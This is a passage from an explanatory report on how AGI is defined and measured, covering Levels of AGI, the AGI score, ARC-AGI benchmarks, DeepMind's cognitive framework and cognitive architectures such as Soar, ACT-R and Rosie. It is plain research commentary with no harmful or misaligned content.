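*Levels of AGI* rates generality only as narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five grades of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. Their objection matters for small projects that copy human cognition. If adding a human-like memory increases the kinds of task a program can do from 10 to 20, the program has become more general, but *Levels of AGI* may well rate it as narrow both before and after.

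The first of the scheme's six principles is to focus on capabilities, not processes. Morris and colleagues cite the success of transformers as a sign that AGI doesn't strictly require brain-like processes. A company therefore can't move its system up a level by showing that the design resembles a brain.

### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It bases its numerical measure of AGI on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a map of human mental abilities that underlies most modern IQ tests. Psychologists built the map over a century by giving people many different tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together.

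The score covers ten domains from the theory, each worth up to 10 percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues gave these results for two OpenAI models:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
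| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Supporters of the cognition-based route often complain that LLMs don't keep learning once training ends, and the zeros for long-term memory storage fit that complaint. Tests in this domain include recalling the gist of a story later and applying a user's earlier correction without a reminder.

The total gives every domain equal weight. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and 10 of those points came from seeing and hearing. Someone who cared mainly about reasoning would weight the domains differently and get a different total from the same results.

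GPT-5's 57% score also dates from 2025. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it had no official scores for checking companies' current claims about newer models.

### Averages that hide a zero

Adding up scores across domains lets a strength in one make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is a mistake because mental abilities depend on one another. For instance, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs long-term memory. In his view, a system should be at least adequate in every domain to count as general.

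The total in the table is an arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average of the domain scores when each is out of 100. A geometric mean instead multiplies the scores together and takes a root, which for ten scores is the tenth root. If there were only two domains, a system that scored 50 in both would have a mean of 50 by either method. A system that scored 100 in one and 0 in the other would still have an arithmetic mean of 50, but its geometric mean would be 0, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. GPT-4 scores zero in four domains, so a geometric mean would reduce its total from 27% to 0.

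Both averages belong to a family of means:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the n domain scores, and p sets how far a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Fourati doesn't pick one value. He averages the results over every p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 an overall score of 7% and GPT-5 24%. (He starts from 58% for GPT-5, where the current version of the AGI score gives 57%.)

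Fourati is right that the ordinary average hides a total failure, but his own numbers depend heavily on how he handles zeros. GPT-5 also has a zero, so its true geometric mean is 0. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which keeps a single zero from making the whole mean 0. If he had used 1% as the lowest possible score, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39%. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish between these two minimum scores, one-millionth and one-hundredth of human ability.

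A zero doesn't always rule out general intelligence either. A deaf person who couldn't do any of the listening tasks would have a geometric mean of 0, however well they did on everything else. Being unable to store new memories is a much more serious obstacle to doing a job or learning a subject. Neither average takes into account which domain has the zero. The ten separate scores are more informative than any single number made from them.

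### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different kind of definition of intelligence. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the ability to learn new skills efficiently and to solve new problems that nobody designed or trained the system for. By this standard, a program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games is highly skilled but may have little intelligence. This standard is the closest to what supporters of AI modelled on human cognition promise, since they often say that a human-like system would learn from less data.

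Chollet built the first ARC-AGI benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, to test the idea. Each task shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid follows from the first by some rule. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The test taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule and requires only knowledge that children usually have by the age of four, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another. Two people who took the private test scored 97% and 98%.

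ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. A task may require several steps in order, or the solver may have to work out a symbol's meaning from the examples. People need about 30 seconds for a typical ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for one in ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, build a model of how the game works, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or pictures of familiar objects, such as a door key, which might suggest that there is a door to open.

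The score for each level compares the number of actions the system took with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to actions taken heavily penalises systems that win by trying everything, and credit for doing better than people is capped. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%. If it had used twice as many actions as people on those levels, it would score 10%.

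ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. This does not mean that an average person can finish every game. The human baseline for each level comes from someone who performed near the middle of those who completed it.

ARC-AGI-3's scoring formula counts only actions in the game, ignoring thinking time and the data used to train the system beforehand. It therefore measures how few actions a trained system needs to learn something new, not how efficiently the system acquired that ability. An LLM trained on most of the internet could outscore a program that had learned like a child from a few thousand examples.

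Aguilera Briones, whose own framework comes up below, reports another criticism of the ARC-AGI approach, that it may measure a talent for one class of puzzle. Researchers also disagree about what makes the games hard. People see the grid as a picture, whereas a model may receive it as a list of numbers. ARC Prize thinks that reading the grid doesn't limit the leading models, because some can win certain games once someone gives them the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend on perception rather than planning. If that is right, a jump in the score might come from a better way of reading grids.

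### Private tests and outside help

A benchmark stops working if developers can train on the answers, so a held-out test keeps its items from them. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones. ARC Prize uses half of the private games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It guards the other half more closely for its competition. It excludes public-game scores from its official leaderboard and, to show why, released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

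Keeping test items private doesn't fully protect a benchmark from models trained on similar material. While checking Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues noticed that the model referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the correct colours in ARC-AGI, but the instructions had not mentioned the colours or the name of the test. They concluded that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI data. A developer can also have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, until a private puzzle differs only slightly from one it has trained on. Chollet and colleagues could not tell how much such training had raised scores, or whether anyone had done it on purpose. ARC Prize tried to make the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones.

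Results can also come from the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and repeated attempts. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses for three public games and then tried them on games the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% both ways. The harness contained strategies people had thought of, which suited some games and not others.

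For this reason the official leaderboard excludes harnesses built for the test. But ARC Prize expects the most general ideas to end up inside the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a trick outside researchers used to get better answers from an LLM.

Chollet says that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This criterion explains why there are three ARC-AGI benchmarks so far, and why a high score on one of them shows only that AI has closed the gap with people on that kind of task.

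### DeepMind's cognitive framework

DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026, when Burnell and colleagues divided cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

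Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system in three stages. Researchers first give it a wide range of held-out tasks for each faculty, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system beats in each faculty. The ten percentiles are not combined into an overall score, so excellent reasoning can't make up for poor memory. A system below the median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. If a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten, it would match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want to examine it further.

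A system's rating depends on which people it is compared with. A system that beats half of all adults with a secondary education at writing computer programs may still be a poor programmer, because most of those adults can't program at all. *Levels of AGI* would compare it with programmers.

So far the framework is mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests, and DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of five of the ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Learning is among the most important faculties for any claim about AGI.

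The framework's categories come from the study of the human mind, but it scores only what a system can do, not how closely it resembles a human mind. For example, psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory, but Burnell and colleagues treat these as mechanisms of the brain that may not matter for AI, and they propose to test only how well a system keeps track of information over time. A system that carefully copied both kinds of human memory would get the same score as one that used an ordinary database, if the two remembered equally well.

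Some researchers think that behavioural tests miss part of what matters. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) proposes that AI has uneven abilities because some brain functions shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, so a system trained only on what people do never learns them. It suggests also training AI on data about how people think. This is a reason to build AI differently, but there is no need to score it differently, because if the missing functions do make intelligence more general, a system that has them should do better on a wide enough set of behavioural tests.

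### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

The AGI score adapts tests that psychologists designed for people. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue against assuming that such tests mean the same thing when an LLM takes them. They compare testing an LLM this way to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

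The main example is a personality test in which people rate statements about themselves from 1 to 5. Some statements are scored in reverse, so agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the extraversion score while agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A model that answers 5 to everything scores 5 on the first statement and 1 on the second. Its average is 3, close to a typical person's, even though its answers don't depend on the statements. Researchers have seen this pattern in real LLMs.

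Psychologists have a way to check for the problem. They treat the score on a test item as:

X = α + λξ + ε

ξ is the underlying trait, such as extraversion or memory, and λ is how strongly the item reflects it. α is how high people tend to score on the item regardless of the trait, and ε is noise. A test has measurement invariance if the same relationship between trait and score holds in both groups. If λ is high for people and near zero for LLMs, then the item tells psychologists about the trait in people and tells them almost nothing about it in LLMs.

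The same could happen with memory. A person who can repeat a long list of digits backwards usually has a good working memory, which also helps with reasoning, but a program can reverse a list of any length with one simple command, whether or not it can reason.

In psychology, "general" intelligence refers to the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. It describes a pattern across many people, not the number of things one person can do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looks for the same pattern in LLMs. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% in people. But newer models tend to be better at everything, which produces this pattern even if the abilities have nothing else in common. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor's share peaked at 92% in 2023–24 and fell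 to 64% among models released from September 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length. The latter group contained only four models, so the fall may not mean much.

These objections most weaken conclusions about untested tasks. A system that remembers a story the next day can remember that story, whatever goes on inside it. But psychologists can predict a person's school results from an hour of testing only because they have checked such predictions on thousands of people. Nobody has done as much checking for AI, so a high score on human tests is weaker evidence that a machine will do well on other tasks than it would be for a person.

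### One claim, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows how much depends on the choice of yardstick. In June 2026 he published DAF-AGI, a framework for judging definitions of AGI rather than AI systems. He tried it on a claim that he put together from public debate: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he got these results:

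| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on a chosen set of tasks | Can pass, if the set is broad enough |
| Ability to replace workers | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Place in Levels of AGI | Fails ("Emerging") |
| Full range of an educated adult's abilities | Fails |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Fails |
| Nothing, because no single threshold makes sense | No verdict |

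The claim sounds demanding largely because it compares a system with a "well-educated adult". The AGI score uses the same comparison, but there a system has to match the adult across all ten domains. Under the claim, a system only has to succeed on many separate tasks, so it could beat the adult at 40 tasks out of 50 and still be unable to remember yesterday's conversation.

DAF-AGI grades each definition of AGI as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether anyone can turn it into a test, whether it requires breadth, whether it specifies whether the system must act on its own, whom it compares the system with, and whether it stays stable over time. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules.

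The audit matters because money can depend on its result. Public accounts suggest that OpenAI's 2019 agreement with Microsoft at first let OpenAI decide whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI was reached, and that an independent panel would verify any declaration that it had been. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones.

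Most definitions of AGI come from people with an interest in the result, which doesn't make the definitions wrong. DeepMind wrote *Levels of AGI* and also builds systems that the scheme ranks. Voss wrote a list of abilities that he thinks AGI needs and runs a company that is trying to build them. Recently, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the research and consulting firm Forrester applied a definition it had published 13 months earlier and concluded that GPT-6 Astra met it. Setting the definition in advance is better practice than choosing it afterwards, but Forrester both wrote the definition and judged the result. Forrester's "competent AGI" is the first of its own four stages and is different from Competent AGI in DeepMind's scheme.

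Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and graded them himself, and he says independent researchers still need to check whether they would give the same grades. But the main result doesn't depend on those grades. Anyone can see that the definitions require different things, and more evidence about what a system can do won't settle which to use.

### Six questions to ask about any claim

The following six questions are this report's own synthesis of the sources above. Some test whether a system is a step toward AGI, and others test whether its progress comes from being modelled on human cognition.

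1. What definition of AGI does the claim use? DAF-AGI shows that the same system can pass one definition and fail another. The answer should also cover who wrote the definition, who applied it and when.

2. What does the system borrow from human cognition? The yardsticks above ignore this, so it needs a separate check. The answer should name something specific, such as a particular psychological theory or a feature of the brain's layout.

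3. Did anyone verify the results on held-out tests? The best evidence comes from private items and an independent tester. A company's own score on public items is much weaker, since even a program that replays human moves can get 100%.

4. Did the borrowed part cause the gain? The usual way to find out is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system and measures what changes. If a network does just as well after its brain-like layout makes way for an ordinary one, the layout wasn't the reason for its success. The harness experiments on ARC-AGI-3 show why this matters, because the same model went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when only the software around it changed.

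5. How broad is the ability? A system may be excellent at one kind of puzzle and useless at everything else. Separate scores for separate abilities help here, because an average can conceal a zero.

6. How does the system compare with its best rival? The comparison should use the same test, a current rival and a similar budget. Chollet and colleagues report that a harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but the cost per task went from $0.81 to $31. A small brain-inspired system that scored less than either might still be the better design for its cost, but that would make it the most economical system on the test, not the closest to AGI.

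## Soar, ACT-R and the Common Model of Cognition

The claim that AI should follow the human mind is much older than LLMs. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, argued that good experiments and separate theories of individual effects would never add up to an understanding of the mind. According to *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021), researchers have tried ever since to build testable theories of cognition as a whole. In his 1990 book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell called for a single set of mechanisms that would explain everything from quick reactions to puzzle solving.

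His own candidate was Soar, which he developed in the 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Their 1987 paper was titled *SOAR: An Architecture for General Intelligence*. Soar's developers still want it to support all the cognitive abilities that people use.

### How Soar makes a decision

Soar keeps its knowledge of how to act in production rules, which are if-then rules that fire whenever their conditions match the current situation. Soar's manual illustrates them with three toy blocks, A, B and C, that start side by side on a table. The goal is a tower with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom. Soar goes through these steps:

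1. Working memory, which holds the current situation, lists facts such as "A is on the table". A rule adds that any block with nothing on top of it is clear.
2. Other rules propose moves, which Soar calls operators. All three blocks are clear and any of them can go onto either of the others, so there are six proposals.
3. Further rules compare the proposals and record preferences, for instance that one move is better than another.
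4. A fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects one move.
5. More rules carry out the move. If Soar has selected "B onto C", they record that B is now on C and no longer on the table. C is no longer clear.

The cycle then starts again, and it continues until a rule detects the finished tower.

In the manual's program, a rule lets Soar choose among the six moves at random. Without that rule, Soar has no basis for choosing, which is called an impasse. It then creates a subgoal to choose a move and runs the same cycle on that problem. With suitable rules, it can simulate each move to see what would follow. Moving B onto C first completes the tower in two moves, while the other five openings need three or four, so Soar records a preference for B onto C, which resolves the impasse.

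Soar also learns from the impasse through a process called chunking. It traces back through its reasoning to find which facts about the original situation the answer depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the answer becomes its action. Here the rule might be to prefer moving B onto C if the goal is to have B on C, C is already in its place on the table, and both are clear. The next time these conditions hold, the rule fires and Soar doesn't have to look ahead.

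*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes chunking as turning slow, deliberate reasoning into fast, automatic reactions. People seem to do something similar when they practise. Soar has no separate planning module. Instead, planning happens when Soar reaches an impasse and has the knowledge to look ahead.

### ACT-R's memory equation

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, also runs on production rules. Its best-known part is an equation for how easily a person can recall a fact:

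B = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + … + t_n^(−0.5))

B is the fact's base-level activation, and t₁ to t_n are the seconds since each time the person used the fact. Each use adds to the activation, but an old use adds less than a recent one.

Suppose someone used a phone number 10 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago. The more recent use contributes 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, and the older one contributes 100^(−0.5), or 0.1. The sum is 0.416, and the activation is its natural logarithm, about −0.88. After another 90 seconds without use, the two uses are 100 and 190 seconds old, and the activation falls to about −1.76.

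ACT-R converts these values into predicted recall times. In the standard version, the time needed to recall a fact is proportional to e^(−B), leaving aside noise and context. The person should therefore take about 2.4 times as long to recall the number after the extra 90 seconds, which a psychologist can test by timing the recall.

Anderson and Lael Schooler proposed a reason for this pattern in 1991. They studied newspaper headlines, parents' speech to children and the senders of Anderson's email. The longer it had been since a word or sender last appeared, the less likely it was to appear on a given day, and the decline followed a curve similar to that of forgetting. A memory that works this way keeps the facts it is most likely to need easy to retrieve. This would be useful to any system that can't search everything it knows at once, so there is a reason to copy this feature of human memory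 even if the goal isn't to imitate people.

Soar's developers copied base-level activation from ACT-R. Soar's memory for facts uses it along with a boost for facts connected to whatever is in working memory. In Laird's example, an agent that has been thinking about money will take "bank" to mean a financial institution, while one canoeing down a river will take it to mean the riverside.

### The Common Model

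In 2017, Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, who works on ACT-R, compared Soar, ACT-R and Rosenbloom's newer architecture, Sigma. They combined the features the three shared into the Common Model of Cognition, which they first called a "Standard Model of the Mind". It has five parts: perception, action, working memory, a long-term memory for skills and another for facts. Most communication between the parts goes through working memory.

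*Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) lists sixteen further assumptions, including that people make a simple decision about every 50 milliseconds and that complex behaviour such as planning comes from a long series of these decisions. The model includes only features that its supporters agree are necessary for human-like cognition. It is deliberately incomplete and doesn't have to run as a program. It therefore doesn't imply that a system with all five parts would be an AGI, or that an AGI would need them.

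Soar and ACT-R still differ in important ways, which *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes in detail. ACT-R's working memory is a small, fixed set of slots, which roughly matches how little people can keep in mind, while Soar's has no limit. Laird thinks the lack of a limit makes it easier to build complex agents in Soar but harder to model how people manage short-term memory. Soar can also use a new rule as soon as it has learned it, while ACT-R has to learn the same rule several times before the new rule replaces the old ones. Researchers who wanted Soar to match human learning closely had to modify it so that it needed repetition too.

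Both differences count against the causal claim, because in each case the more human-like design remembers less or learns more slowly. A good fit to human data doesn't show whether a feature is useful or just a limitation.

### Fits to human data

One of the closest fits to human data comes from the Remote Associates Test, in which people see three words, such as "swiss", "cake" and "cottage", and have to find a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). Jule Schatz built Soar models that search a large store of word associations, using spreading activation to favour words connected to the prompts. Laird reports that the best model accounted for 98% of the variation in how difficult people found the problems (R² = 0.98).

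This is good evidence that people search their memories in a similar way to the model on this task, though the figure is for the best of several models. It is much weaker evidence of general capability. The model had its word associations from the start, and a program that finds "cheese" the way a person does may not be able to do anything else.

Another Soar program, PROPS, handles a wider range of tasks. It receives written descriptions of rules and turns them into skills through practice. Bryan Stearns used it to reproduce people's learning curves in mental arithmetic, text editing, working-memory training and task switching. One mechanism accounts for several tasks, as Newell wanted from a unified theory. But these are all laboratory tasks, and the program starts with a description of what to do.

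Rosenbloom, in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, concedes that neither cognitive architectures nor LLMs have been very good at producing one system that closely matches people across many areas. Researchers usually build and test a separate model for each task. The models share an architecture, but a person supplies different knowledge for each.

### The brain-imaging comparison

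The Common Model has also done well in a test against brain scans. In *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*, Stocco, Sibert and colleagues used scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task. They matched each of the model's five parts to a brain region, for example working memory to part of the prefrontal cortex. They then tested whether the regions influenced each other's activity along the paths the model predicts.

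Their method, dynamic causal modelling, uses an equation of this form:

dy/dt = Ay + Cx

Here y is the activity of the five regions and dy/dt is how fast it changes. The matrix A contains the strength of each region's influence on the others, and Cx is the effect of outside events, such as a picture appearing on a screen. A theory of the brain's layout determines which entries in A can differ from zero. The researchers fit each theory to the scans and compare how well they fit, allowing for the number of connections each uses.

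Stocco and colleagues compared the Common Model with six alternatives. Three sent all communication through one central region, and the other three passed signals along a chain from perception to action. The Common Model "vastly outperforms" all six, on each task and overall. In *The Structured Mind at Rest*, Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022) also found that the Common Model performed best, using scans of 168 people who were lying still with no task.

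However, every alternative used the same five regions, so the test couldn't show that five is the right number. Five regions can have 20 one-way links between them. If each link can be present or absent, 2^20, or about a million, layouts are possible, and Stocco and colleagues tested seven. The paper's co-authors included the creators of the Common Model.

Hake, Sibert and Stocco, in *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data*, dealt with part of this problem by starting with the scans. For every pair of regions, they checked whether past activity in one helped to predict activity in the other. The resulting layout agreed with the Common Model on 22 of 25 possible connections, counting each region's influence on itself. It also had direct links from perception and action to long-term memory, which the Common Model lacks. This is better evidence because the researchers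 didn't choose the candidates in advance, but it came from the same collection of scans and the same five regions.

Together, the studies support the Common Model as a rough map of how large areas of the brain influence one another, but they don't test Soar's rules or ACT-R's equation. They also provide no evidence about what a machine with this layout could do, because they didn't test one, and the layout alone doesn't make a machine capable.

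### Rosie, which learns games from instruction

The best evidence of general capability in this tradition comes from Rosie, a Soar agent that learns new tasks when a person explains them in English. Kirk taught it 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe, Sudoku and river-crossing problems (*Learning Hierarchical Compositional Task Definitions through Online Situated Interactive Language Instruction*, 2019). Other researchers have taught Rosie to make deliveries with a mobile robot and, in simulation, to patrol a building.

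*Learning Hierarchical Symbolic Representations to Support Interactive Task Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (Kirk and Laird, 2019) describes an example lesson in which a teacher sets up a finished game of tic-tac-toe with red and blue blocks and tells Rosie that the goal is to have three captured locations in a line. Rosie has no definition of "captured", so it asks for one, and the teacher explains that a location below a red block is captured. Rosie then asks what "in a line" means. Once it has both definitions, it checks them against the blocks and finds the winning row.

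Rosie needs only one example and, like most people, learns the rules of tic-tac-toe without playing millions of games. It can also reuse what it learns, such as by applying "three in a row" to Three Men's Morris, an older board game with a similar goal. If a word has different meanings in two games, Rosie tries each meaning on the current board and asks the teacher if it still can't tell which one applies.

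This is also a kind of generality that a single chess or Go program lacks. But Rosie learns a game's rules, not how to play it well, and relies on Soar's ordinary planning to choose its moves. It also had quite extensive knowledge before the first lesson. Kirk and Laird list colours, shapes, sizes, counting, adding and spatial relations such as "diagonal" and "between", as well as labels such as "pawn" and "knight". The list includes the concepts Rosie needed for the games in their evaluation. In a held-out test, someone else would choose the games after the developers had finished the list.

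Rosie's vision and robot arm also limit what it can do. According to *A Demonstration of Interactive Task Learning* (2016), the arm couldn't put disks on pegs, so the researchers taught Rosie the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three blocks and three locations. Rosie's parser handles only a restricted part of English. Laird says Rosie doesn't get very far without close human guidance, because it can't form new abstract concepts by itself.

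### Why these systems stayed narrow

Laird has graded Soar on fifteen abilities, most of them from a list Newell drew up in 1990. He gave it eight "yes" grades, five "partial" and two "no". The "no" grades were for a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. He graded both language and learning "partial", though Newell had given Soar a "yes" for learning.

Laird doesn't think eight out of fifteen means that Soar is more than halfway to human-level AI. A "yes" shows that some Soar agents have an ability, but the ability may not be broad enough for everything a general agent would have to do. After 40 years of work on Soar, he feels that something essential is still missing, above all a way for an agent to start with the architecture and some inborn knowledge and teach itself the rest.

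The difficulty with Soar is filling its memories with useful knowledge. Capacity doesn't seem to be the problem, since those memories have held tens of millions of rules, facts and past experiences and still worked in real time. The largest Soar system built, TacAir-Soar, has just over 8,000 rules. In the 1990s it flew simulated military aircraft on a wide range of missions and talked to other pilots in standard military language. But people had to work out what a pilot knows and turn it into rules, and those rules were little help with anything except flying. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is largely about this kind of work.

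Soar can't easily close the gap by learning, either. Chunking only reorganises knowledge the agent already has or can obtain while it works on an impasse. Chunking also requires reasoning that would give the same result every time, so Soar doesn't use it for decisions that depend on numerical estimates of reward. Soar has no automatic way to add facts to its long-term store or to learn to recognise new kinds of object from what it sees. An LLM gets much of its breadth from learning that doesn't require programmers to direct it fact by fact.

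Rosenbloom accepts that LLMs have far more breadth, but says they lack two things that many cognitive architectures have: learning while they work, and deliberate reasoning that includes reflecting on their own thinking. He sees no reason in principle why a cognitive architecture couldn't have as much knowledge as an LLM, as long as it could still search that knowledge quickly enough. People can also read a cognitive architecture's rules, which makes its mistakes easier to explain than those of a network with trillions of numbers.

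The point about learning while working is the stronger of the two, and it matches GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories in the AGI score. The point about reasoning applies to what Rosenbloom calls "pure" generative systems, but companies now train their models to reason at length before they answer. His claim about what is possible in principle may be right, but nobody has shown it in practice without an LLM. Rosenbloom says cognitive architectures don't currently achieve comparable breadth unless they include something like an LLM.

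Several groups have tried exactly that:

- *VAL* (2023) learns tasks from instruction, as Rosie does, but uses an LLM for parts of language understanding that older systems often got wrong.
- *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses LLMs to write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language.
- *CogRec* (2025), a system that recommends products, asks an LLM for advice when Soar reaches an impasse. Chunking then stores the answer as a permanent rule, so Soar can handle similar cases without asking again.

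CogRec addresses the problem of filling Soar's memory by using an LLM to supply knowledge, which Soar then stores. But if the LLM's output is wrong, chunking can make the mistake permanent.

LLMs can also help with older models, with some supervision. In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT translate a simple counting program between ACT-R and Soar. About 70% of the first attempts contained syntax errors, and experts had to correct the results before they worked. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are well behind today's models, so the error rate is weak evidence of what LLMs can do now.

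### OpenCog and NARS

Two other architectures have aimed at AGI from the beginning without trying to match psychological data closely. One is OpenCog, the project of Ben Goertzel, whose search for a book title led to the term AGI. OpenCog stores knowledge in one large shared network so that separate programs for reasoning, learning and directing attention can build on one another's results. In 2008, Goertzel and his colleagues described related software that controlled virtual dogs in the online world Second Life. The dogs could learn tricks such as fetching by watching demonstrations and receiving rewards.

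Pei Wang, who created the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and time. Every belief in NARS is therefore open to revision, and each is stored with two numbers. Frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the belief, and confidence is w/(w + 1), where w is the amount of evidence and the 1 is an adjustable setting. If three of four observed swans are white, "swans are white" has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. If 300 of 400 are white, the frequency is the same but the confidence is above 0.99.

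In 2023, Ali Beikmohammadi and Sindri Magnússon compared a version of NARS with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, in a range of simulated environments. NARS was competitive, particularly where the same action could have different results. That is a respectable result for a general reasoning system, because Q-learning was designed for such tasks. But Q-learning dates from 1989, and neither matching it in small simulations nor getting virtual dogs to fetch comes close to matching people across the range of cognitive tasks.

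### What LLM agents have taken over

An LLM agent is an LLM inside a harness that lets it remember, plan and use tools. Some of its parts, such as working memory and long-term memory, share their names with parts of older cognitive architectures, so an agent can look like one of those architectures with an LLM at its centre. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) examined how far this resemblance holds. Using work published up to July 2026, they compared ten older architectures, including Soar and ACT-R but not OpenCog or NARS, with eight general agent frameworks and 42 more specialised systems.

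Fan and Lan looked at what each part does rather than what it is called. Many agents have a searchable store of past information, and so does ACT-R. But in ACT-R a fact becomes harder to recall as time passes, competes with other facts and takes longer to retrieve when its activation is low. A database that returns every entry equally quickly has none of these properties, even if its developers call it a memory. Fan and Lan therefore graded each feature from 0, for a shared idea or label, to 4, for a mechanism that changes its future behaviour in response to experience.

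Fan and Lan found that modern agents already have substantial parts of the older cognitive architectures. Some learn what to keep in memory, recover from particular kinds of failure, build up reusable skills or ask for help when they are unsure. In many cases, though, Fan and Lan found no evidence that developers had taken the idea from a cognitive architecture. Engineers had often arrived at similar solutions independently, so these agents' success doesn't necessarily show that copying human cognition works.

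What Fan and Lan did not find was certain combinations of features:

- a memory in which activation affects both how quickly the agent recalls something and what it does next, as in ACT-R
- an impasse that opens a separate subproblem, with the solution then becoming a permanent rule, as in Soar
- a small shared workspace that ideas compete to enter, where the winner goes out to the whole system and the outcome affects which ideas get in later
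- intentions that last until there is a reason to reconsider them, together with the power to change methods partway through a task
- a measure of uncertainty that controls how much computing the agent uses, when it interrupts its work and when it stops

Fan and Lan dropped a sixth combination from their list after finding that a recent system, GraSP, already had it. Existing systems may turn out to have the others too. A second person had not yet checked Fan and Lan's grades independently.

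LLM agents can already do a great deal without these combinations, but adding them might make agents more reliable or help them learn on the job. Fan and Lan propose testing this by adding each combination to an agent, comparing it with the closest existing system, and deciding beforehand what result would count as failure.

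## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and other brain-inspired networks

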